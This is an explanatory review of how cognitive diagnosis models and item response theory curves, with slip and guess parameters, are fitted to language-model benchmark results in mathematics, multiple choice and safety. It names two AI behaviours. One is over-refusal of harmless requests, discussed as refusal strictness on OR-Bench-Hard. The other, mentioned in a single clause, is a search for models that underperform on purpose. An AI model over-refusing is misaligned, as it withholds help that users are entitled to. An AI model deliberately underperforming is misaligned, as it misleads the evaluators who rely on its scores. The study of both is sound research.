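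The "and" rule can also hide a student's skills. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Shang, Erosheva and Xu, 2021) describes a classic data set in which 536 middle school students answered 20 fraction subtraction problems that test eight skills. All but one of the problems require subtracting numerators. DINA predicts that a student who can't do this will fail those 19 problems except by guessing, so the answers reveal almost nothing about the student's other skills. DINA also needs a problem for each skill that requires only that skill in order to tell all the skill profiles apart, but only two of the eight skills have one.

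### Fitting 28 skills at once

With 28 skills, there are 2²⁸ possible profiles, or about 268 million. The usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, computes the probability of each respondent's answers under every profile and weights the results by how common each profile is. For 2,765 language models, it must compute about 740 billion probabilities in every round of fitting, each a product over 903 items. It also has to estimate how common each profile is, though there are about a hundred times as many profiles as scored answers.

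Liu, Xu and Gu avoid the sum by estimating each language model's profile directly, one skill at a time. This leaves about 77,000 ones and zeros to estimate for the language models and 25,000 for the Q-matrix.

Liu, Xu and Gu built a first Q-matrix from the text of the problems. They ran each question, together with its solution, through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and grouped similar problems, with a penalty for merging problems from different official MATH categories, such as algebra and geometry. This produced 28 groups of at least ten problems each. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then summarised the skill each group seemed to need, and they checked its summaries against the groups' most distinctive words. In this first Q-matrix, each problem requires only its group's skill.

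The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. For each language model and skill, it compares how probable the model's answers are with the skill and without it, holding everything else fixed. It then draws a one or a zero at random, with odds that follow from the comparison.
2. For each problem and skill, it compares how probable all the language models' answers to that problem are if the problem requires the skill and if it doesn't. It combines the result with a prior that favours the first Q-matrix, and again draws a one or a zero.
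3. It re-estimates each problem's slip and guess from the success rates of the language models that currently have all the required skills and of those that don't. It averages these estimates over rounds, giving later rounds less and less weight.

For the MATH data, the prior gave each entry of the first Q-matrix a 90% chance of being correct. Each problem has 27 zeros in its row, so under the prior alone it would gain about 2.7 extra skills on average. An extra skill becomes more likely than not once the answers are more than nine times as probable with it as without it. At the average slip and guess rates that Liu, Xu and Gu later estimated, five wrong answers from models that have the problem's other skills but lack the extra one would be enough. With 2,765 language models, the answers will usually outweigh the prior, but they can do so too easily if many of the models descend from the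 same base model and repeat its mistakes.

### How well the algorithm recovers known skills

Liu, Xu and Gu first tested the algorithm on simulated answers, for which they knew the true profiles. They ran 64 settings with 100 data sets each. In every setting, they replaced 10% of the entries in the starting Q-matrix with coin flips. The table shows four of these settings, each with 3,000 respondents and a 90% prior.

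| Skills | Items | Slip and guess | Q-matrix entries correct | Single skills correct | Whole profiles correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 100% | 99.7% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 100% | 98.2% | 61.0% |
| 30 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.8% |

The algorithm is also fast. The largest setting, with 3,000 respondents, 2,000 items and 30 skills, took under seven minutes on average.

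The second row is the closest to the MATH data. With an error rate of 1.8% per skill, about four in ten profiles of 30 skills contain at least one mistake. Skills are probably even harder to diagnose in the real data, because the estimated slip and guess rates separate capable from incapable models less well than rates of 0.3 for both.

The simulations generated every answer from DINA, with local independence built in and no item needing more than three skills. They show that the algorithm can fit DINA, but they don't test whether DINA describes language models. The mathematical guarantee that Liu, Xu and Gu cite assumes that every possible profile occurs among the respondents, and 2,765 language models cannot cover 268 million profiles.

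### Slips and guesses on MATH Level 5

The original data came from a public leaderboard of open models and covered 4,491 language models and 1,324 problems. Liu, Xu and Gu dropped every model and every problem with an average accuracy below 5%, which removed 38% of the models and 32% of the problems. Average accuracy in the remaining data was 26%.

The average guess was 0.15 and the average slip was 0.53, so a language model with every skill a typical problem requires would still fail it more often than not. (The paper gives the second figure under a symbol it defined as the probability of success, but the figure's correlation of −0.88 with a problem's accuracy makes sense only for a slip.) Knowledge tracing researchers would reject such a high slip, since even the looser of their fixed limits keeps it below 0.5.

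A high slip also makes a wrong answer weaker evidence than a right one. At these averages, a right answer multiplies the odds that a model has the required skills by 3.1, while a wrong answer divides them by only 1.6.

Liu, Xu and Gu plausibly attribute the high slips to the difficulty of the problems. In DINA, two problems that require the same skills can differ only in their slip and guess parameters. If one problem is much harder, those parameters have to account for the difference, so "slip" reflects difficulty more than carelessness. But part of the correlation of −0.88 is automatic, because a problem with a high slip will have low accuracy whatever the cause.

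They do not report how well DINA fits the answers or compare it with another model. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), which presents a physics test for students, checks fit by comparing the correlations between items with the ones DINA predicts, looking for an average discrepancy of 0.07 or less. It also reports the slip and guess of every item. For MATH, item-by-item values would let readers see whether the slip of 0.53 is typical or comes from a group of very hard problems.

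### How the answers changed the Q-matrix

Liu, Xu and Gu describe three patterns in the revised Q-matrix and illustrate them with 45 problems chosen to cover all 28 skills. The revision left the required skill unchanged in 14 of these problems. For example, a problem about a sum of powers of the imaginary unit still requires only the skill "Nonlinear Root and Complex Numbers".

Another 29 problems kept their original skill and gained at least one more. One is to find the smallest distance between the origin and a parabola. It was originally assigned "Range of Functions" and gained "Solve Equations", which makes sense because the solution ends with an equation.

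The revised Q-matrix no longer assigns the remaining two problems their original skill. Text clustering had placed one of them, in which two quadratic equations share a root, under complex numbers. The revised matrix instead lists equation solving and the range of functions, which is arguably better because the solution hardly uses complex numbers.

Other changes are harder to defend. Adding up the odd integers between 500 and 700 now requires "Game Theory with Integers". A problem about a system of three linear equations requires seven skills, including "Word Problem with Percentage". Liu, Xu and Gu call several of these additions noise. They justify others, but sometimes with arguments that could justify almost any addition. For example, they defend adding "Circles and Angles" to a problem about repeatedly applying a function by pointing to a deep mathematical link between the function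 and rotations of a circle.

One possible explanation is that the algorithm uses extra skills to represent difficulty. Suppose only the strongest language models solve a problem, and these models have nearly all the skills. Listing seven skills as required then picks out those models, even if the problem needs only two. The fit improves, but the skill names become misleading. For example, a skill called "Word Problem with Percentage" is no longer about percentages if its items include linear systems.

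### What the profiles say about model families

Averaged over all language models, estimated mastery ranged from 0.31 for modular arithmetic to 0.50 for integer constraints and for common divisors. The Qwen family was strong on nearly every skill, with most estimates between 0.55 and 0.75. Most estimates for Gemma, LLaMA, Phi, Yi, Mistral and Mixtral were between 0.25 and 0.45. DeepSeek models were the most uneven, with estimates of 0.58 on common divisors and 0.20 on vector operations. An overall score would not show this difference.

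Newer generations usually did better, but LLaMA 2 outperformed LLaMA 3. The plain accuracies show the same order (28.5% for LLaMA 2 and between 12% and 16% for LLaMA 3, 3.1 and 3.2), so it is not an artefact of DINA. The filter may be responsible. If most LLaMA 2 models scored below 5%, Liu, Xu and Gu would have dropped them and kept only unusually good ones.

Across language models, average mastery had a rank correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, which Liu, Xu and Gu take as support for the estimates. But because the profiles rank the models almost exactly as accuracy does, any new information must be in the differences between skills. Those differences most need to be checked against fresh problems.

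### Three other diagnoses of language models

Other groups have estimated separate skills without slip or guess parameters. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of accounting and finance. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) and *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered mathematics and other subjects.

| Study | Language models | Items | Skills | Source of the Q-matrix | Mastery |
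|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xu and Gu | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Text clusters, revised using the answers | 0 or 1 |
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Human experts | Continuous |
| Zhang and colleagues (mathematics) | 41 | 2,599 | 35 | A language model, with expert checks | Continuous |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | A language model, then text clusters | Continuous |

The financial study has the most carefully built Q-matrix. Three annotators each wrote one question on each of 70 concepts from China's accountancy exam, then checked one another's questions and labels. Every language model answered each question ten times. Kuang and colleagues then estimated mastery by matrix factorisation, which fits a small set of hidden factors to reproduce both the answers and the Q-matrix.

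The models' rankings by mastery and by accuracy differ much more here than on MATH. GLM4 came first with 40 mastered concepts, although its accuracy was only 63%. One version of Doubao mastered 34 concepts and had an accuracy of 84%. If each question tests one concept, and mastering a concept means answering its questions correctly, GLM4 got nearly all of the 120 questions on its 40 concepts right and only about 12 of the other 90. That is possible but would be surprising. The factorisation may instead be counting some concepts as mastered even though GLM4 got questions on them wrong.

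The evidence for the method does not settle this. The method reproduced 94% of the answers, compared with 75% for the best alternative, but Kuang and colleagues tested it on the same answers they had used to fit it. In a case study, they took two concepts that Claude 3.5 had not mastered according to the method and confirmed that the model had failed all six questions on them, which was already clear from the scores.

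Zhang and colleagues estimated 22 areas of mathematical knowledge and 13 cognitive abilities, such as diagnosing errors, each on a continuous scale. They used multidimensional item response theory, which estimates several abilities for each respondent at once. Estimates from different benchmarks agreed fairly well. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in all three mathematics benchmarks, 14 had rank correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks.

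They also predicted answers to unseen items, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.77 and 0.89. A model with a single ability could only score 0.5, because Zhang and colleagues gave all unseen items the same difficulty and the model therefore predicted the same chance of success on each. The comparison shows that the skill labels carry information, but not that 35 abilities predict better than one ability combined with a measure of each item's difficulty.

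In their Q-matrix, none of the 2,599 mathematics items is labeled as requiring a procedure to be carried out accurately, while about 60% are labeled "synthesis and evaluation". The language model that assigned the labels evidently used some of the categories in an unusual way, and the experts checked only a tenth of its item labels.

Arda and colleagues tested their labels more directly by having three engineers judge 780 pairs of skills and questions. At least two of the three accepted 84% of the pairs. Arda and colleagues also retrained their model from different random starting points, and the estimated skills had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. The correlation for a rival model without named skills was about zero, and no more than 0.43 after they rotated the results to match as closely as possible. A fixed Q-matrix therefore makes the estimates repeatable, but if it contains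 mistakes, the estimates will be wrong in the same way each time.

### Four causes of an apparent slip

An apparent slip may be a real lapse, or it may come from a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a skill missing from the Q-matrix.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for faulty questions in samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found 26 that were badly written and one with a wrong answer in the key. One of the badly written questions describes a farm with ten stalls at the start and twenty by the end. A sample of 270 high school mathematics questions from another benchmark, MMLU, had only two faulty ones. These counts are minimums,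 because the method misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key.

A wrong answer key can even reverse the meaning of an item's score. One question in the SVAMP benchmark describes 28 cookies divided equally among 14 bags and asks how many bags there are. The answer is 14, but the key lists 2, so a model scores a point if it carelessly divides 28 by 14 and loses the point if it reads the question properly. On such an item, slip and guess can add up to more than 1.

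Vendrow and colleagues did not examine MATH, but wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain an average slip of 0.53. If a faulty item has a slip of 1 and a sound one has a slip of 0.1, a fault rate of 9%, as in GSM8K, raises the average slip only to 0.18. Nearly half of the 903 problems would have to be faulty to reach 0.53. Liu, Xu and Gu's filter would also have removed many of the problems with wrong keys, since few models give an answer that matches a wrong key.

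A skill missing from the list can have a much larger effect. Suppose a problem has a true slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.15, and 40% of the models with the listed skills lack another skill that it needs. The overall success rate of the models with the listed skills is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, so the estimated slip is 0.40. This could happen with one of the 45 published MATH problems, where the task is to find the constants in an equation whose graph is given only as drawing code. A language model may be able to handle the equation but not the code, and none of the 28 skills covers working with such code.

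Some failures on items that seem easy are systematic, even though they look like slips. Vendrow and colleagues found that several models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Treating these errors as independent slips would greatly overstate how much evidence each new failure adds.

### Where apparent guesses come from

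MATH problems are not multiple choice, so blind guessing should rarely work. An average guess of 0.15 therefore needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is memorisation. The problems and their solutions have been public since 2021, so a language model may have seen them in training. Assuming blind guesses succeed 2% of the time, memorisation would be a sufficient explanation if about 13% of the models without the skills had memorised a typical problem.

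Another possibility is that a problem contains a shortcut, as the one with the drawing code does. The code includes the equation's formula because it has to specify the curve it draws. A model that reads the code can get the constants just by changing the signs, without the reasoning about intercepts in the official solution. The code can therefore cause slips in models that can't read it and guesses in models that can.

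Unnecessary skills in the Q-matrix also raise the estimated guessing rate. If the matrix lists seven skills for a problem that requires only two, many models that can solve it will be classified as lacking the required skills, and their right answers will be treated as guesses. Given how many skills the algorithm added, this may explain much of the 0.15.

A table of right and wrong answers often can't distinguish these causes, but a few further checks can:

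| Possible cause | What it does | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Raises the slip, sometimes close to 1 | Strong models agree on a different answer |
| Ambiguous question | Raises the slip | Strong models split between answers, and agree once someone fixes the wording |
| Skill missing from the Q-matrix | Raises the slip | The same models fail other items that need the missing skill |
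| Real lapse | Raises the slip | The same model succeeds on most other attempts |
| Memorised answer | Raises the guess | Success disappears when the numbers change |
| Shortcut | Raises the guess | Success survives new numbers but disappears without the clue |
| Unnecessary skill in the Q-matrix | Raises the guess | Models without the skill do as well as models with it |

The first two checks require the models' answers as well as their scores. They follow the reasoning of Vendrow and colleagues, who expected good models to disagree with a wrong answer key, and with one another about a badly written question. Models fail most of the time on MATH Level 5, so inspecting every failure would be impractical. An evaluator could start with the problems on which the best models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

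*Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* screened for guesses in a similar way, by fitting a second statistical model to flag items on which weak students did suspiciously well.

### Is mastery all or nothing?

DINA assumes that a language model either has a skill or lacks it. Shang and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each respondent a mastery score between 0 and 1 for each skill. The respondent's chance of a right answer is then a weighted average of its chances under each possible skill profile. For the earlier item 1/2 + 1/3, a respondent with scores of 0.8 on skill A and 0.5 on skill B counts as having both skills with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Its chance of success is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38, whereas DINA could predict only 0.80 or 0.10.

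Shang and colleagues found that allowing partial mastery fitted the answers better for both the fraction subtraction data and an English test, and could substantially change the conclusions about who had mastered which skills. Their model reduces to DINA if all the mastery scores are 0 or 1, so an evaluator can use the data to judge whether partial mastery is needed.

Partial mastery seems likely to suit language models better too. A model may solve short modular arithmetic problems and fail long ones, which a single yes or no can't describe. DINA has to put such a model in either the upper group, where its failures count as slips, or the lower group, where its successes count as guesses. This could account for much of the average slip of 0.53. The fractions in Liu, Xu and Gu's profiles are probabilities that a model has a skill completely, so a value of 0.5 means that the evidence is evenly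 balanced, whereas a partial mastery score of 0.5 means that the model has half of the skill. Fitting both versions to the same MATH answers and comparing their predictions on held-out answers would directly test whether partial mastery suits these models better.

Arda and colleagues' results raise doubts about whether prediction requires separate skills. They hid some of the answers and predicted them from the rest. Their model with 100 skills reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, while a simpler model with one ability per language model and two numbers per item reached 0.86. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the simpler model learned its two numbers directly from each item's answers, while the model with 100 skills estimated an item's difficulty from its text. For the same reason, the simpler model can't make predictions about a new item until some language models have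 answered it.

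## Do the data call for guess and slip? Ability curves fitted to many models

In Arda and colleagues' study, a simpler model predicted the hidden answers better than a model with 100 separate skills. The simpler model comes from item response theory, a family of models in which the chance of a right answer rises smoothly with ability. Ability is continuous, with no line between having a skill and lacking it. Guess and slip are optional additions to the curve, so an evaluator can fit it with and without them and compare the results.

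### One item under four curves

Write θ for a respondent's ability, on a scale where the average respondent has 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The two-parameter curve is

P(right answer | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. A one-parameter curve, or Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. Under both curves, the chance of success approaches 0 for very weak respondents and 1 for very strong ones.

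The three-parameter curve adds a lower limit *c*, and the four-parameter curve also adds an upper limit *d*:

P(right answer | θ) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The lower limit plays the part of the guess probability, and 1 − *d* plays the part of the slip probability.

Suppose the item 1/2 + 1/3 has difficulty 1, discrimination 1.5, lower limit 0.25 and upper limit 0.90. For a language model with ability 2, *a*(θ − *b*) is 1.5, and the two-parameter curve gives 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82. The three-parameter curve gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.82 = 0.86, and the four-parameter curve gives 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.82 = 0.78. The table adds three other abilities and a one-parameter curve with discrimination 1.

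| Ability | One parameter | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

If the discrimination is very high, the four-parameter curve becomes a step. Respondents whose ability is below the item's difficulty succeed with probability *c* and those above it with probability *d*, which is the slip-and-guess rule. If all the items also have the same difficulty, *c* and *d*, the model becomes the two-class mixture.

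When discrimination is moderate, able respondents fail quite often even without a slip parameter. On the two-parameter curve in the table, a model with ability 2 fails 18% of the time. If the data don't require a slip parameter, able models can still fail, but their failure rate keeps falling towards zero as ability rises.

Leaving out the slip parameter when models do slip can distort the ability estimates. Suppose a test has ten easy items (difficulty −2) and ten hard ones (difficulty 2), all with discrimination 1.5. Under the two-parameter curve, a model that solves every easy item and eight hard ones has an estimated ability of 2.93. One careless error on an easy item lowers the estimate to 2.57, as much as another error on a hard item would, because with equal discriminations the estimate depends only on the total score. If the curve has an upper limit of 0.98, the same error lowers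 the estimate only from 3.00 to 2.98.

### 192 models on eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared all four curves on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They collected one answer per item from each of 192 language models, with sampling randomness set to zero. On most of the benchmarks, refusing a harmful request counts as right, but on OR-Bench-Hard the right response is to answer a harmless request that looks harmful, and on TruthfulQA it is to answer truthfully. They fitted each benchmark separately, so the repeated measurements of a language model are its answers to different items from one benchmark. The statistical model treats those answers as independent given a single ability.

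To compare the curves, they used two criteria that start from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed answers:

- AIC is −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2 for every parameter, so an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth including.
- BIC replaces that 2 with the logarithm of the sample size, which for about 170 models raises the hurdle to roughly 2.6.

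Lower values are better for both. The table gives the change relative to the two-parameter curve, so a negative number favours the richer one.

| Benchmark | Items | AIC, adding guess | AIC, adding guess and slip | BIC, adding guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | +1,132 | +2,834 | +2,772 |
| HarmBench | 296 | −60 | +895 | +863 |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | +450 | +1,090 | +1,821 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | +1,066 | +3,284 | +3,532 |
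| AHB | 676 | +603 | +2,049 | +2,723 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | +2,880 | +5,756 | +6,990 |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | +183 | +400 | +809 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +1,554 | +2,997 | +4,106 |

Adding a guess parameter improved AIC only on HarmBench, and adding a slip parameter did not improve it on any benchmark. The curve with the best BIC never had more than two parameters.

The improvement on HarmBench is small. Its 296 guess parameters raised the log-likelihood by about 326, or 1.1 each, just above the 1 per parameter that AIC requires. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a lenient judge may be responsible. A language model scores the HarmBench answers, and if it sometimes accepts a harmful answer as a refusal, even the most compliant models will pass some items. The guess parameters would then reflect the judge's errors rather than guessing by the models being tested.

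The evidence on slips is much weaker than the table suggests. A four-parameter curve can always reproduce a three-parameter one by setting the upper limit to 1, so its best fit can't be worse. Yet the AIC figures imply that the four-parameter curve had a lower log-likelihood on five of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the fitting algorithm, which had to estimate up to about 5,000 parameters from some 170 models. Default priors on the limits may also have contributed. The same problem seems to affect the guess parameter on AdvBench and OR-Bench-Hard, where the three-parameter curve fit worse than the two-parameter one. Only SORRY-Bench, Health-ORSC and TruthfulQA allow a meaningful test of slip. On these, adding the slip parameter raised the log-likelihood by 0.1 to 0.5 per item, no more than a useless parameter can by fitting noise.

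The BIC comparison also calls for some caution, because it favored the one-parameter curve on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dismiss this result, since discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark and likelihood-ratio tests overwhelmingly rejected equal discriminations. They attribute it to BIC's heavy penalty when a benchmark has hundreds of items and only about 170 models. But the penalty is just as heavy for guess parameters, so if BIC can be wrong about discrimination, its rejection of guess parameters is weak evidence too.

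BIC can switch from rejecting discrimination parameters to favoring them when each item has more responses. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), the two-parameter curve did better than the one-parameter curve on both criteria, with a BIC of 634,670 against 660,308. The published figures imply about 315 items with some 6,000 responses each. The discrimination parameters raised the log-likelihood by about 48 each, far more than even BIC requires. The two curves still produced almost the same ability estimates, with a correlation of 0.977.

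### Why small samples give unstable curves

An item's discrimination can be hard to estimate even without guess and slip. Suppose every model above a certain ability refuses a request and every model below it complies. A steeper curve always fits these responses better, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. With few models, some items will split them this way by chance.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by randomly splitting the models in half and fitting each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same items in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so their high discrimination in the first half was mostly chance.

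They then added priors that make extreme values less plausible, and the figures rose to 68% and 76%. They use these priors in all their later analyses, including a search for models that underperform on purpose, but not in the comparison of the four curves. In that comparison, most fits with two or more parameters stopped at the iteration limit, though Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say this changes none of the verdicts. They also count every model as a separate respondent, although 36 of the 192 belong to the Qwen family and may make similar mistakes.

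### More than one kind of safety

A single safety ability would not explain the answers across all eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the 134 models with complete scores, estimated each one's ability on every benchmark and looked for a few underlying factors that would reproduce the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors after the benchmarks that depend on them:

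- Refusal strictness raises scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB and lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard.
- Truthfulness links TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm links AdvBench and Health-ORSC and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The number of factors is uncertain. Two of their criteria selected three, and another selected two. When they fitted several abilities directly to the individual answers, BIC was best with two. Predictions for held-out models improved a great deal with a second ability, less with a third and only slightly with a fourth. They conclude that at least two abilities are needed.

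The number of abilities an evaluator fits affects which failures look like slips. A model that refuses almost everything does well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. If an evaluator fitted a single safety ability to both benchmarks, the model's failures on OR-Bench-Hard would look like slips by a very safe model, although they come from the same tendency to refuse that produced its high HarmBench score. Leaving out an ability in this way is the continuous counterpart of leaving a skill out of the Q-matrix.

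Refusal strictness is also not quite a capability in the sense of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, because beyond some point being stricter makes a model less useful. The idea of "failing despite having the skill" is therefore less meaningful for refusal strictness than for fractions.

### Multiple-choice questions

Refusal benchmarks don't have a model choose among a few options, so they have no chance level for a guess parameter to capture. Guessing should be easiest to detect on multiple-choice questions, which do have a chance level.

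Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter curves to translated versions of two benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and models write out their own answers. Global MMLU has four-option questions on many subjects, and the study used 400 of them in seven languages. Just over 100 models were tested on each benchmark. The curves were fitted separately for each language and, within MMLU, for each of six subject areas, which made 53 data sets.

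The table shows the average loss per answer, which is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of answers. Lower values mean a better fit.

| Benchmark | One parameter | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 0.426 | 0.389 | 0.389 |
| MMLU | 0.180 | 0.127 | 0.124 |

On MMLU, the typical probability that the fitted model gives to the observed answer is 83.5%. Adding a discrimination parameter raises it to 88.1%, and adding a guess parameter as well raises it to 88.3%. The three-parameter curve fitted better on 43 of the 53 data sets. It fitted slightly worse on the other ten, which again suggests that the extra parameter is hard to estimate.

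Dhar and colleagues measured fit on the same answers they used for fitting and report neither AIC nor BIC, but their results allow a rough AIC comparison. Adding guess improves fit on MMLU by 0.003 per answer. With 103 answers per item, that is about 0.3 per item, well short of the 1 that AIC requires. Only the Spanish medical questions reach about 1. Adding discrimination improves fit by 5.5 per item on MMLU and 3.8 on MGSM, enough to satisfy both AIC and BIC. So even on multiple-choice questions, these data support discrimination but give little support to guess.

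The extra parameters also made it harder to shorten the MMLU test. For each curve, Dhar and colleagues kept the most informative half of the items and used them to rank models left out of the fitting. The one-parameter selection reproduced the full ranking perfectly in the median data set. The rank correlation was 0.83 with two parameters and 0.69 with three, about the same as for a random half.

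Other multiple-choice results are mixed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 3,000 models to compare two- and three-parameter curves for short tests that adapt to the model. At the strictest of three stopping rules, adding the guess parameter reduced the average error in predicting a model's full accuracy from 6.8 to 3.2 percentage points on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 4.9 to 2.3 on TruthfulQA. On WinoGrande, where guessing should have mattered most because each question has only two options, it increased the error from 2.5 to 4.8 points, although the two-parameter test used nearly three times as many items.

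Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated all four parameters for 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The average lower limit was close to chance on three multiple-choice benchmarks (0.24 on MMLU and HellaSwag, 0.26 on ARC), but it was also above zero on GSM8K (0.15) and MATH (0.07), where models write their own answers. The average upper limits imply slip rates of 8% on GSM8K, 17% on MATH and 50% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems.

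These slip rates probably reflect difficulty, as in the MATH Level 5 analysis by Liu, Xu and Gu. Zhou and colleagues tested only 12 models, so each item's four parameters are estimated from at most 12 answers. Their difficulty estimates rarely exceed 1, while the best models have abilities above 3. A curve with those values predicts that the best models will solve almost every item, so their failures can be fitted only by lowering the curve's upper limit. The extra parameters also did little to improve predictions of held-out answers. With Zhou and colleagues' proposed fitting method, accuracy was 79.5% with one parameter, 75.6% with two, 79.7% with three and 80.0% with four.

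### Do item parameters survive translation?

If an item's parameters describe the underlying problem, they should be similar in every language. Dhar and colleagues tested this by correlating the rankings of the same items between pairs of languages. To check for estimation noise, they also split the models in half and compared the estimates from each half within a language.

| Parameter of the three-parameter curve | Between languages, MGSM | Between languages, MMLU | Between halves of the models, MGSM |
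|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.47 | 0.51 | not given |
| Guess | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | about 0.10 | 0.62 |

A question's difficulty carries over moderately well from one language to another, but its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, hardly carries over at all. Noise can't explain why discrimination changes so much between languages, because two separate groups of models largely agree on it within one language. Discrimination seems to depend more on the question's wording in a given language than on the problem.

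The result for guess is harder to interpret. Dhar and colleagues suggest that some items allow a certain rate of success in any language. But the correlation is just as high on MGSM, which is not multiple choice. When few weak models attempt an item, the data hardly distinguish a high guess value from low difficulty, so guess may be stable partly because difficulty is.

Translation changes even the difficulty of many individual items. After adjusting for how hard each language is for the models overall, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the MGSM items they tested and 32% of the MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English. In Swahili, the MMLU figure was 69%. The average shift across all the items tested changes the chance of success by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. All their models had fewer than 20 billion parameters,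 so larger ones may cope better with translation.

These shifts matter for studies that assume an item is equally hard in every language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *The Masked Advantage* to separate a model's proficiency in a language from its access to local cultural knowledge. They find that, after allowing for proficiency, local languages give better access than English in 98% of reported cases. However, their culturally neutral questions were originally in English, while most of the cultural ones were originally in the local language. If translation tends to make questions harder, it would lower local-language scores on the neutral questions and English scores on the cultural ones. Both effects would produce an apparent advantage for the local language.

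### Why guess and slip add so little

Slips may be rare. The best evidence comes from *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, in which Land and Bikel (2026) fitted four-parameter curves to 19,164 items from multiple-choice and answer-comparison tests, using responses from 114 models. They avoided much of the instability by first estimating the models' abilities from a simpler curve and then fitting each item separately. The curve's upper limit was above 0.999 for 64% of the items, so the strongest models almost never failed them.

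Many of the low upper limits came from wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel compared how well upper limits of 0 and 1 fitted each item's answers. Of the 200 items where the fit most favoured 0, 95% had a wrong key, according to a language model that reviewed other models' judgements. On these items, stronger models were *less* likely to match the key. A slip parameter can therefore be very useful for finding bad questions, even if models seldom have real lapses.

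These results still allow for a small slip rate. If 30 of the models were strong enough to reveal an item's upper limit and each had a 2% chance of slipping, all 30 would get the item right 55% of the time. The estimated limit would be close to 1 for about half the items, which is near the share Land and Bikel found.

It is also possible that slips and guesses are common but the two-parameter curve absorbs them. As Land and Bikel point out, a curve without an upper limit has to account for strong models' failures through its difficulty or discrimination. The item 1/2 + 1/3 shows how well this can work. Its four-parameter curve has discrimination 1.5, a guess probability of 25% and a slip probability of 10%. A two-parameter curve with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.7 gives nearly the same predictions over most of the scale:

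| Ability | With guess and slip | Flatter curve without them |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

At abilities between −1 and 3, the curves are never more than 5 percentage points apart. The success rate of 30 models of similar ability has a standard error of up to 9 points, so an evaluator with 170 models could hardly tell the two curves apart on one item. The evaluator would conclude that the item discriminates poorly, when it actually discriminates well and has a high guess rate.

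The curves separate only at the ends of the scale, where studies have few models. If abilities follow a normal distribution, fewer than one model in 170 is below −3. Researchers also often remove the most useful cases. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, discarded the weakest 0.1% of models and every item with an average accuracy above 95%, and Li and colleagues did the same. This was reasonable, because extreme scores make the fits unstable and very easy items provide little information about differences in ability. But the weakest models show most clearly where a curve's lower limit is, and a strong model's failure on a very easy item is the clearest sign of a slip. Zhang and colleagues' cultural study kept only models with more than 35% accuracy on every set of questions, which excluded models near chance. Dhar and colleagues chose the highest-ranked models in their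 size range.

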